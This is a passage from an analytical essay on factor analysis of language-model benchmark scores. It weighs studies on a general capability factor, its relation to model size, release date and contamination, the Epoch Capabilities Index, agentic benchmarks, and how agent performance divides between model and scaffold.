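*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported keeping a single factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance. The researchers also gave ten recent models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box it has already found empty. The best models matched or exceeded people on the text versions but did much worse when they had to read the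 same information from a picture. In one comparison, GPT-5's score on the search task rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the image. A strong general factor describes how models rank against one another, so even the top-ranked model can have large gaps in its abilities.

### Why the number of factors differs

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five factors, which differs from the counts in the other studies. The study covered 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks, and used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep.

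| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the structure | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then a comparison of models | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85 percent of the variance | 8, uncorrelated |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | Parallel analysis | 5 |
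| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | 1 general, 6 narrower |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |

These results contradict one another less than the last column suggests. One reason for the differences is the rule for keeping factors. In a table of pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is roughly

(1 + √(tests / models))²

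With 44 tests and 60 models this is 3.4, far above the cutoff of 1 that Maimon and colleagues used. They also required their factors to cover 85 percent of the variance, which further raises the number of factors when much of the variance is specific to single tasks. Their checks show that the eight factors are stable, but not that eight is the right number.

Maimon and colleagues then rotated the factors, a standard step that redistributes the same variance so that each test loads mainly on one factor. Their rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. A general factor therefore could not appear above the eight even if one existed, because its variance would be spread among them. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that allows correlated factors, so a general factor can still be calculated from their results.

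The choice of tests matters just as much. A narrow factor can appear only if several tests in the battery depend on it. Hardy and colleagues treat BIG-Bench Hard as a single benchmark, so it has one narrower factor in their analysis, but Kearns divided it into 19 parts and found five factors within it. Small batteries of broad benchmarks favour a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which tracks the general factor over time, is the extreme case, with a first component that explains 90 percent of the variance in five benchmarks.

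Near-duplicate models can make the formula above underestimate the largest noise eigenvalue. Developers made most entries on an open leaderboard by training one of a small number of existing models a little further, or by merging two models. A thousand variants of one model add a thousand rows to the table but very little new information. For 19 tests and 4,395 models, the formula puts the largest noise eigenvalue at 1.14. If the models carried only as much independent information as 100 unrelated ones, it would be 2.1, and some of the smaller factors that Kearns kept might not exceed it. Kearns dropped 181 models with missing results but did not remove near-duplicates.

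The general factor itself seems robust to this problem. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, removing near-duplicates more strictly each time, and got very similar results. However, their strictest method compared the models' names, so it would miss related models with quite different names.

### What remains after adjusting for size

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce a general factor on its own. To test this, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted each of the 19 scores from a model's parameter count. Size explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variance, depending on the task. Kearns then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not explain. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average correlation between human intelligence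 tests.

Kearns nevertheless concludes, from a comparison of factor models, that the general factor is a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor model, which ignored size, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the tests' shared variance, and a language model's size explained 47 percent of the differences in that factor. In Kearns's preferred factor model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance.

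But the preferred model includes size and also replaces the ordinary model's straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores cannot fall much below the guessing rate or rise above 100 percent. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and there the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve therefore explains why the general factor split, and adjusting for size made almost no further difference.

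Model size explains more of the correlation between factors in the older sample. Burnell and colleagues report that the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Controlling for size with a standard formula lowers the correlation between comprehension and reasoning from 0.51 to 0.25, between comprehension and language modelling from 0.43 to 0.14, and between reasoning and language modelling from 0.22 to −0.04. These figures are imprecise because the sample has so few models. Its largest model was also about 1,300 times the size of its smallest, which gave size an unusually large influence.

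Hardy and colleagues estimated the effects of model size on the general and narrower factors together, accounting for who submitted each model and how its developers trained it after the initial stage. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the narrower factor for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.52. It had little effect on the other five narrower factors. They rate the reliability of the general factor's slope at 0.97 out of 1, which means that the factor rises with size at nearly the same rate in different parts of the data, not that size accounts for 97 percent of the factor.

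Training choices raised some of the narrower factors and lowered others. Models that used a chat format, which had usually been trained to follow instructions, were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to a test of exact instruction-following but 1.03 units lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between the two. Burnell and colleagues had found something similar in the older models, where instruction training was associated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50).

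It isn't clear that an analyst should adjust for size. Larger networks may have more of one general ability that raises every score, in which case the adjustment removes part of what the analyst wants to measure. Or they may simply have room for more separate skills, so that size, like the tool budget, makes unrelated scores rise together. Correlations would fall after the adjustment in either case, so we can't tell from the fall from 0.64 to 0.48 which explanation is right.

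Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size can be trained on text that differs greatly in amount and quality. The remaining correlation of 0.48 probably partly reflects these differences, so it is not a measure of how much of the general factor is unrelated to scale.

### Shared training data and contamination

Nearly all language models learn from much the same internet text, which doesn't raise the correlations if they have all learned it equally well. Differences in training can raise them a lot, but researchers rarely have the information to adjust for those differences. Burnell and colleagues knew the amount of training text for only 19 of their 29 models. They found no clear relation between that amount and any of the three factors, but most of the 19 had trained on nearly the same amount, so a relation would have been hard to detect.

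Contamination is a more specific problem, which occurs when a model's training data contain a benchmark's questions, so that the model can score well from memory. It could weaken or strengthen the general factor. If a developer's data include one benchmark, only that score rises, which weakens the benchmark's correlations with the others. If some developers' data include many benchmarks and other developers' data include none, many scores rise together, and the general factor partly measures exposure to test questions. This is the tool-budget argument with leaked questions in place of tools.

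No study in the table removed contaminated scores. Hardy and colleagues came closest when they tried to measure how much a model's source matters. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9 percent of the variance in scores, its architecture for 4 percent, and the type of training after the initial stage for 2 percent. The contributor's share reflects data, computing power and training methods as well as any leaked questions, so it does not isolate contamination. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent, though about 90 percent of that group stayed in the top 10 percent, so the highest places on the leaderboard evidently depended on more than general ability.

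The correlations stayed positive after researchers removed near-duplicates and, separately, after they adjusted for parameter count. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor remained when they drew different samples of questions. Nobody has yet adjusted for size, shared ancestry, training data and contamination in one analysis. The largest samples are also becoming outdated, because the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The leaderboard never included the leading commercial models.

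### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI covers the leading models and uses the general factor to compare them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. This is difficult because few models have results on the same benchmarks. Benchmarks go out of use when they become too easy, and old models have no results on the new ones.

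Epoch AI solves this with a version of the item response formula in which whole benchmarks take the place of single tasks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the steepness of its curve. The method estimates these numbers together from all the available scores. Suppose an old model was tested only on benchmark A and a new model only on benchmark B. Scores from other models tested on both show how much harder B is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale.

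The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model that scores 160 overall. Highly specialised models can get low general scores even if they excel in their own field.

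Like the Rasch model, the index assumes a single ability, so evidence for a general factor must come from the benchmark scores themselves. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings from different benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small gap between the last two figures is good evidence that most of what the benchmarks share is general.

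The figures have two weaknesses. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. And a benchmark that covers models from many years will correlate with almost any other, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything. Among models released within a few months of one another, the correlations can be much weaker. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because each benchmark's scores help determine the index.

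### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for variation in benchmark scores that a general dimension leaves unexplained. In a principal component analysis, the first component explained about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks that contribute most to it have weights between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single subject dominates. The second component was at the edge of the range that parallel analysis attributes to noise, and the rest looked like noise.

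Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. This method is common, but it probably makes the first component look stronger, because a score taken from models that did similarly on other benchmarks will tend to agree with those benchmarks.

The second component has large positive weights on four benchmarks: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). Its main negative weights are on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26), a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why it is called Claudiness. The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so Claudiness describes a model's profile of strengths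 and weaknesses, not its overall capability.

All four benchmarks with large positive weights on Claudiness are agentic, meaning the model must act over many steps in an environment. The Agent Company simulates office work, OSWorld and OSUniverse require the model to operate a computer, and in the Factorio environment it builds factories in a video game. Three of the twelve main benchmarks in the first component are also agentic: SWE-bench Verified, GSO-Bench (making software run faster) and Balrog (a set of games). Epoch AI's results therefore don't describe only bare models. None of the four Claudiness benchmarks is among those twelve, perhaps because they depend less on the general factor, or only because few models had taken them.

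Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs results on different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them. The second explanation is the tool-budget argument applied to training. Claudiness is slight evidence for it, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports it, though such training could improve other abilities too.

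A new benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for could separate the two possibilities. If the general factor is deep, models with high general scores should also do well on this benchmark. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

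## Does the general factor survive on tasks that need tools?

Most of the benchmarks used as evidence for the general factor test language models without tools, and the factor might weaken once tools do part of the work. David Krakauer argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it has already begun to weaken. In his account, the factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were all building larger models in much the same way, and then weakened as models specialised and began using tools such as code interpreters and web search for procedural work.

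### The case for a decline

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the analysis uses small subsets of the models and benchmarks. The main battery has five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). 19 models had scores on all five. A smaller battery without GPQA Diamond covers 22 models.

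To see whether the factor changed, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the principal component analysis in each. The table gives the share of variance that the first component explained, with the number of models in brackets.

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3) | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
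| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4) | too few models |

Krakauer treats the fall from 92 to 77 percent as a real divergence among models. The models within each period came out only months apart, so general improvement over time can't explain much of the correlation.

The second piece of evidence is a change in how heavily the first component weights each benchmark. Krakauer added models in order of release and measured the angle between the old and new sets of weights each time. On five benchmarks, most additions rotated the component by one to three degrees, but DeepSeek V3, released in late 2024, rotated it by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer interprets this to mean that general ability came to depend more on knowledge and less on procedural work, because tools had taken over the procedures.

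### Why the data do not test the tool explanation

None of the batteries contains a task that requires tools. The 14 benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, but only about a fifth of the models had a score on it, and no battery includes it. Krakauer acknowledges that the benchmarks were designed for models without tool access. Tools may have caused the decline, but that is an interpretation added to the results.

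The decline itself is also uncertain. On five benchmarks, shares of 92 and 77 percent correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. With only seven models in each period, a difference that large in the correlation between a single pair of benchmarks would arise by chance nearly half the time. Averaging over ten pairs makes the comparison only somewhat more precise, because all ten correlations are calculated from the same few models.

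The 64 percent figure for the latest period is even weaker evidence for a general factor. Krakauer ran a version of parallel analysis that shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real relation between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still explained at least 64 percent of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty, and with four models it would do so more often. Krakauer could not apply the test to the latest period, and it never supported a second factor in the seven analyses where it could be applied.

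The rotation is small and depends on one model. Two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees, almost as much as adding it did. This suggests that the rotation comes from DeepSeek V3's unusual profile and its large influence on a sample of 19, rather than from a change in the meaning of general ability for all later models.

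Krakauer also cites HumanEval's weight, which was 0.45 in the five-benchmark battery and only 0.20 in a battery of six. But the second figure comes from nine models and a battery that adds MMLU-Pro, which hardly correlates with HumanEval (0.04). Because the two figures describe different tests and different models, they don't show a change over time. Within the four-benchmark battery, HumanEval's weight rose to 0.54 in mid-2024, when procedural work was supposedly becoming less important.

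When Krakauer subtracted the general factor (the first component) from the five sets of scores, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is arithmetic, though Krakauer interprets it as a hidden trade-off between abilities. If five benchmarks correlate equally and an analyst subtracts each model's average score, the five remainders must add to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The correlations between the remainders are then exactly −1/4. Two pairs remained clearly positive, MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). They may indicate narrower factors for hard reasoning and routine execution, but the second component explains only 7 percent of the variance.

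Saturation could explain a decline in the correlations without any change in how models work. A benchmark is saturated when most models score too close to its maximum for it to distinguish between them. The average score in Krakauer's data rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two middle periods. As scores bunch near the top, luck and small differences in testing account for more of the remaining variation, and the correlations fall.

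*BenchScope* (2026) does not find the growing diversity that Krakauer describes. It estimates how many independent dimensions a benchmark's tasks measure, and reports that this number fell over successive groups of systems, both on variants of SWE-bench and on the Open LLM Leaderboard. That result concerns tasks within benchmarks, so it doesn't directly contradict Krakauer, and saturation may have affected it too.

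### One factor across tool-using and ordinary tasks

A better test needs benchmarks of both kinds and many more models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering, so the paper treats each model at each reasoning setting as a separate configuration. Zhu kept 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, but the main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

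Zhu classes four of the benchmarks as economic because they imitate paid work or require several steps with tools. GDPval consists of professional tasks, and judges compare the results from different models. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, a model completes tasks by typing commands on a computer. In τ²-Bench, a model serves a simulated customer and changes records through tools, while τ³-Banking adds a large collection of bank documents that the model must consult. The other eight cover knowledge, science, long documents and instruction-following, but one of them, Terminal-Bench Hard, is also agentic.

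Every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. If tools had broken up the general factor, the economic benchmarks should have correlated much more with one another than with the rest. Parallel analysis also retained only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, far above the 1.79 expected from noise, and the second was 0.91, below its noise threshold of 1.57.

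Haznitrama and colleagues had also found a single factor in Artificial Analysis data, with loadings above 0.76 on all ten benchmarks. The agreement is reassuring, though the two studies used the same company's tests and probably many of the same models.

### How much of the factor is release date?

Because newer models tend to be better at everything, Zhu adjusted for release date, much as Kearns had adjusted for model size. The method fits a straight line for each benchmark *j*:

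z_j = a_j + b_j d + r_j

Here z_j is a configuration's standardised score, d is its release date, and r_j is the part of the score that date doesn't predict. A second factor analysis then uses the r values in place of the scores. If two benchmarks correlated at 0.80 with each other and at 0.70 with release date, for example, the correlation left after the adjustment would be

(0.80 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.61

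A single extracted factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the general factor was. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the differences between configurations on this factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6 percent.

That drop of 14.9 points fell just short of the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect. More importantly, its 95 percent interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data do not establish that the share fell. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the share started higher, at 90.2 percent, and dropped by 24.1 points. In the main sample, parallel analysis still retained a single factor after the adjustment.

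Like adjusting for size, this adjustment has the problem that it also removes real progress. What remains is still useful because it describes models of similar age, which are the ones a buyer or safety tester usually has to choose between.

### An agentic factor, if the analyst extracts three

Zhu's three-factor solution contains something like an agentic factor. After the date adjustment, the four economic benchmarks each load more heavily on it than on the other factors: 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.84 for GDPval, 0.54 for τ³-Banking and 0.50 for τ²-Bench. Terminal-Bench Hard also loads on it, at 0.82. A second factor covers academic knowledge, and a third covers physics and hard reasoning.

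There are good reasons not to rely on this pattern. Zhu tried three standard rules for choosing the number of factors, and none of them gives three. The loadings are imprecise, with an interval for τ²-Bench that runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The agentic factor also reflects more than agentic skill, because a knowledge test that penalises invented answers loads on it at 0.69, more than either of the two τ benchmarks. The third factor correlates at 0.67 with the agentic factor and at 0.72 with the knowledge factor, so all three have much in common.

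Zhu then left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks in two ways. The first used each configuration's average score on the eleven. The second used each configuration's scores on three factors, estimated without the omitted benchmark. The average explained 77 percent of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 81 percent. On a scale where a benchmark's total variance is 1, using the three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

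Parallel analysis indicated that one factor was enough, but several factors predicted better than one index. These results are compatible because the same correlations can easily produce both.

In a hypothetical set of four agentic benchmarks and eight others, correlations are 0.85 within each group and 0.75 between groups. The average correlation is 0.80, close to Zhu's 0.79. By construction, the agentic benchmarks share something that the other eight lack, but the first two eigenvalues are 9.8 and 0.7, so parallel analysis would keep only the first. Adding more models would not change this, because the threshold for the second eigenvalue never falls below about 1.

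When one of the four agentic benchmarks is predicted from the other eleven benchmarks, their overall average explains 73 percent of its variance. Two averages, one for the three remaining agentic benchmarks and one for the eight others, explain 81 percent. The narrower agentic ability is real and useful for prediction, but the general factor is so strong that this ability adds less than one benchmark's worth of variance. Parallel analysis is therefore a poor way to show that no narrower factor exists, although it guards well against mistaking noise for a factor.

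However, Zhu's gain in prediction does not prove that an agentic ability exists. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, by 0.048 on the same scale, so they captured some structure throughout the battery rather than something special to economic tasks. Part of the gain may also come from better weighting, since a plain average counts a noisy benchmark as much as a precise one.

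The result also depends on the prediction method. Zhu's main figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, and a similar linear method gave almost the same gain (0.036). But with two methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly dividing the data at cut-off points, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks. Their squared error was higher by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other, about five or six times the linear gain.

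The reversal probably has more to do with the trees than with the benchmarks. The trees already predicted worse than ridge regression when given only the average, and with three inputs, 96 configurations leave few cases for each split. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method, so the linear result was chosen as the main one after the data were available. A new set of scores, analyzed with a method fixed beforehand, would be a stronger test.

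### Can ordinary tests predict agentic scores?

If the same general ability affects both kinds of task, scores on ordinary tests should predict scores on agentic ones. Studies of this question seem to reach incompatible conclusions.

The oldest and most optimistic result comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they analysed 77 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The first principal component of the models' scores on standard benchmarks explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three explained about 97 percent. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating such components to success on two early collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. A curve fitted only to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's agent performance. Programming ability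 had the greatest influence on the predictions.

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite. They compared about a dozen models' scores on general benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two parts of τ²-Bench. Most correlations were weak and negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K while rivals scored above 92, yet it repaired software about as well as they did.

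Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, had more success with 14 recent models. They searched nearly 60,000 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks for the 100 that best predicted each of four agentic benchmarks. To test the method, they left out one model, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's agentic score. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. The correlation was 0.89 on two of the benchmarks but only 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified.

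| Study | Models | Range of ability | Relation between ordinary and agentic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 in the main analysis | Wide, with GPT-4 predicted from weaker models | Accurate prediction |
| Qin and colleagues | About 12 | Narrow, with most general scores between 80 and 90 | Weak, mostly negative |
| Song and colleagues | 14 | Recent models | Rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.89 |
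| Zhu | 96 configurations | Wide, across providers and reasoning settings | All positive |

The range of ability can account for much of the difference. Suppose general and agentic scores correlate at 0.8 across all models, and a researcher selects models whose general scores vary only a quarter as much. The expected correlation falls to

(0.8 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.25²) = 0.32

With 12 models, the estimated correlation will usually fall between −0.3 and 0.75, and will be negative about one time in six. Several negative correlations are less surprising than they look, because they all come from the same few models. One model that has modest general scores but is an excellent agent lowers many of the correlations at once.

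Saturation narrows the range of scores further. Nearly all the models that Qin and colleagues compared had reached the 80s on MMLU and GSM8K, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60 percent. The general tests no longer separated the models, so they couldn't predict how the models would differ on other tests. A harder general test might have predicted those differences.

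These two explanations don't fully account for the contrast with Song and colleagues, whose sample was almost as small. Differences in method probably matter too. Qin and colleagues took the general scores from each model before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and often to use tools, but took the agentic scores from the finished model. Anything post-training added could therefore weaken the correlation. Qin and colleagues also collected scores from developers' own reports. Song and colleagues used finished models for both general and agentic scores, ran all the agents in one scaffold, and used individual questions selected for how well they distinguish between models.

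The choice of questions also supports a general factor. SWE-bench Verified consists of text, but 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict scores on it involved images, and many of these were visual puzzles. Understanding images can hardly matter for repairing software. The puzzles were useful because they separated stronger models from weaker ones, as we would expect if some general difference between models affects both tasks. But we would see the same result if some developers trained their models better on everything at once.

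The low average error is less impressive than it sounds. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error of the four, 2.1 points, but also the least accurate ranking of the models, which suggests that the models' scores were close together. Song and colleagues also warn that errors may grow for new models unlike the 14 they used.

Even the least favourable of these studies contains some evidence that agentic tasks share a common ability. Qin and colleagues note that a few models, including GLM-4.5 and LongCat-Flash, did well on several kinds of agentic benchmark. They then turned recorded agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions. For example, a model might see the first steps of a software repair and have to choose the next one. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified, although the researchers had to leave at least four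 of the earlier models out of the comparison.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses runs from software repair to construct tests for models before post-training, and compares the results with the finished models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers command-line work more broadly. Across ten models, the rank correlations between the test results and the Terminal-Bench scores were between 0.80 and 0.93. The transfer has limits, since Kimi K2 ranked fourth of the ten at software repair but eighth on Terminal-Bench.

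The findings conflict mostly because the researchers compared different sets of models. Across a wide range of models, scores on ordinary tests predict agentic results well. Among strong models of the same generation, average scores on older general tests do little to predict which model is the better agent, and scores on questions closer to agentic work predict it considerably better.

### When every model has the same tools

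None of this evidence distinguishes integrated competence from tool breadth. Artificial Analysis runs every model in a single harness, so every model has the same tools on a given benchmark. The tool term δ_j t_ij in the extended equation from the first section is therefore constant across models within each domain, and it drops out of the correlations whether a tool adds 2 points or 60.

This rules out unequal tool budgets as an explanation of Zhu's result. The single factor must come from differences among the models themselves, including how well their developers trained them to use tools of this kind.

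But the result can't show how well the factor would hold up among agents with different tools. If Artificial Analysis tested the generalist and the toolbox agent, it would take the model out of each and run both models in its own harness. The toolbox agent would lose its six specialised tools, so the leaderboard would compare a strong model with a weak one and wouldn't show whether the tools had made up for the weak model. The four benchmarks that Song and colleagues tried to predict have the same limit, because all their agents ran in OpenHands, a scaffold for software work.

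Testing all the models in a different shared scaffold would probably change their ranking very little. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between models' estimated abilities in one reference scaffold and in other scaffolds. This doesn't show how the results of a factor analysis would change if each agent used its own tools.

The closest study to such an analysis is *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026). They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 54 benchmarks in areas including software repair, finance, biology and mathematics. Each model ran once in a common harness, Terminus-2, and once in its developer's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI), giving 16 combinations of model and harness. Even the benchmarks that began as ordinary question sets became agentic, because the models could write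 files and run programs while answering.

With a single fixed harness, the first principal component explained 73.7 percent of the variance. Across all 16 combinations, where the harness varied, it explained 67.1 percent, so the general factor remained dominant. The harness also added a second component, which explained 10.1 percent of the variance and separated the developers' own harnesses from Terminus-2.

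The second component is doubtful by the usual rule, because its eigenvalue with 54 benchmarks is about 5.5, and the noise formula in the previous section gives a largest eigenvalue of about 8 for a table of this size. But noise would be unlikely to divide the combinations by harness, so the component probably reflects a real difference between harnesses. Shi and colleagues observed such a difference in the agents' behaviour. Claude Code and Codex let a model check and revise its work repeatedly, while Terminus-2 moves it through planning, execution and completion without a built-in step for correction.

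The choice of models also made a general factor easier to find in this study. The eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest, to Claude Opus 4.6, then among the strongest available. Such a wide range strengthens the correlations between benchmarks. Even so, some specialised benchmarks were hard to predict from the others, including one on financial analysis and one on reading biological figures.

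More importantly, the differences between the harnesses don't test tool breadth. All four give a model general-purpose tools for working on a computer. None has a specialised tool for, say, finance but not biology, so the tool term still doesn't vary between domains as the tool-breadth hypothesis requires. The developers' own harnesses also ran only their own models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of Claude Code, for instance, from that of Claude. No known factor study gives agents different tools for different domains, so the evidence for a general factor on tool-using tasks comes from agents with almost equally good tools.

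## How much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold?

Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same scaffold, but on some public leaderboards developers enter agents with scaffolds of their choice. Those leaderboards make it possible to estimate how much of the difference between agents comes from their models and how much from their scaffolds. On two coding benchmarks, models account for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in ability where the data can separate model effects from scaffold effects. But the same model's score can still differ by 30 points between scaffolds.

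### Adding two abilities together

The simplest assumption is that a scaffold helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues make this assumption when they split an agent's ability into a model part θ_m and a scaffold part θ_s. The probability that model *m* in scaffold *s* solves task *j* is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m + θ_s − β_j))

where β_j is the task's difficulty, as before. They fitted the formula to published results from four coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out with an ability of 2.61, the scaffold ForgeCode with 0.77 and Claude Code with −0.71. On a task with a difficulty of 2.5, the formula therefore gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 71 percent chance of success in ForgeCode and a 35 percent chance in Claude Code.

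The model's ability and the scaffold's ability add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), not in percentage points. An extra 1.0 of scaffold ability raises a 50 percent chance of success to 73 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 98 percent. A scaffold can therefore add many more points to one model's score than to another's, even if it suits both models equally well.

Ge and colleagues compared adding the model's and scaffold's abilities with seven other ways of combining them. They tested each method by predicting results held out of the analysis, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sum scored 0.939 and no alternative did better, so they concluded that the abilities add up without special interactions between particular models and scaffolds.

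This is weak evidence for addition, because two very different formulas scored 0.937. One used only the larger of the two abilities, which would mean that a good enough scaffold makes the model irrelevant. The other used only the smaller, which would mean that the weaker part limits the agent. The test can hardly tell these apart because most of its accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, as the psychometrician Okan Bulut points out in *Model or Scaffold?*

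A second check, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, is more convincing. The benchmark's developers ran many models in their own scaffold, Terminus 2, and other teams submitted results for the same models in other scaffolds. Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities once from the Terminus 2 results alone, where the scaffold is constant, and once from all the results with the additive formula. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974. They should have diverged if the formula had included scaffold effects in its estimates of model ability.

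The correlation is so high partly because the two sets of data overlap. The average model appeared in only three scaffolds, one of which was Terminus 2. A stricter version by Bulut, which left every Terminus 2 run out of the second estimate, produced the correlation of 0.95 in the previous section.

Estimates of individual scaffolds' abilities are much less certain. Of the 72 scaffolds that Ge and colleagues ranked, 46 appear only once in the data. A scaffold that appears once with a strong model tends to get a high rating, and nobody can tell from one result how much of that rating is due to the scaffold.

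### Separating model, scaffold and pair

Bulut's equation for an agent's ability has a third term:

θ = μ_m + γ_s + δ_ms

Here μ_m is the contribution of the model, γ_s is the contribution of the scaffold, and δ_ms is whatever is peculiar to that pair. The method estimates how much each term varies from agent to agent. A variance partition then divides each of the three variances by their sum, so the model's share is

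σ²_μ / (σ²_μ + σ²_γ + σ²_δ)

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's only if they test the same models in several scaffolds and run several models in the same scaffolds. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in scaffold X, and model B has an ability of 0 in scaffold Y. The gap may come from the models, the scaffolds, or both. If A is also tested in Y and has an ability of 1.5 there, then X adds 0.5 over Y for A, and A is 1.5 ahead of B in Y. If the two contributions simply add up, B should reach 0.5 in X. If B reaches 1.2 instead, and the difference is too large to be luck, then switching from Y to X helps B more than it helps A.

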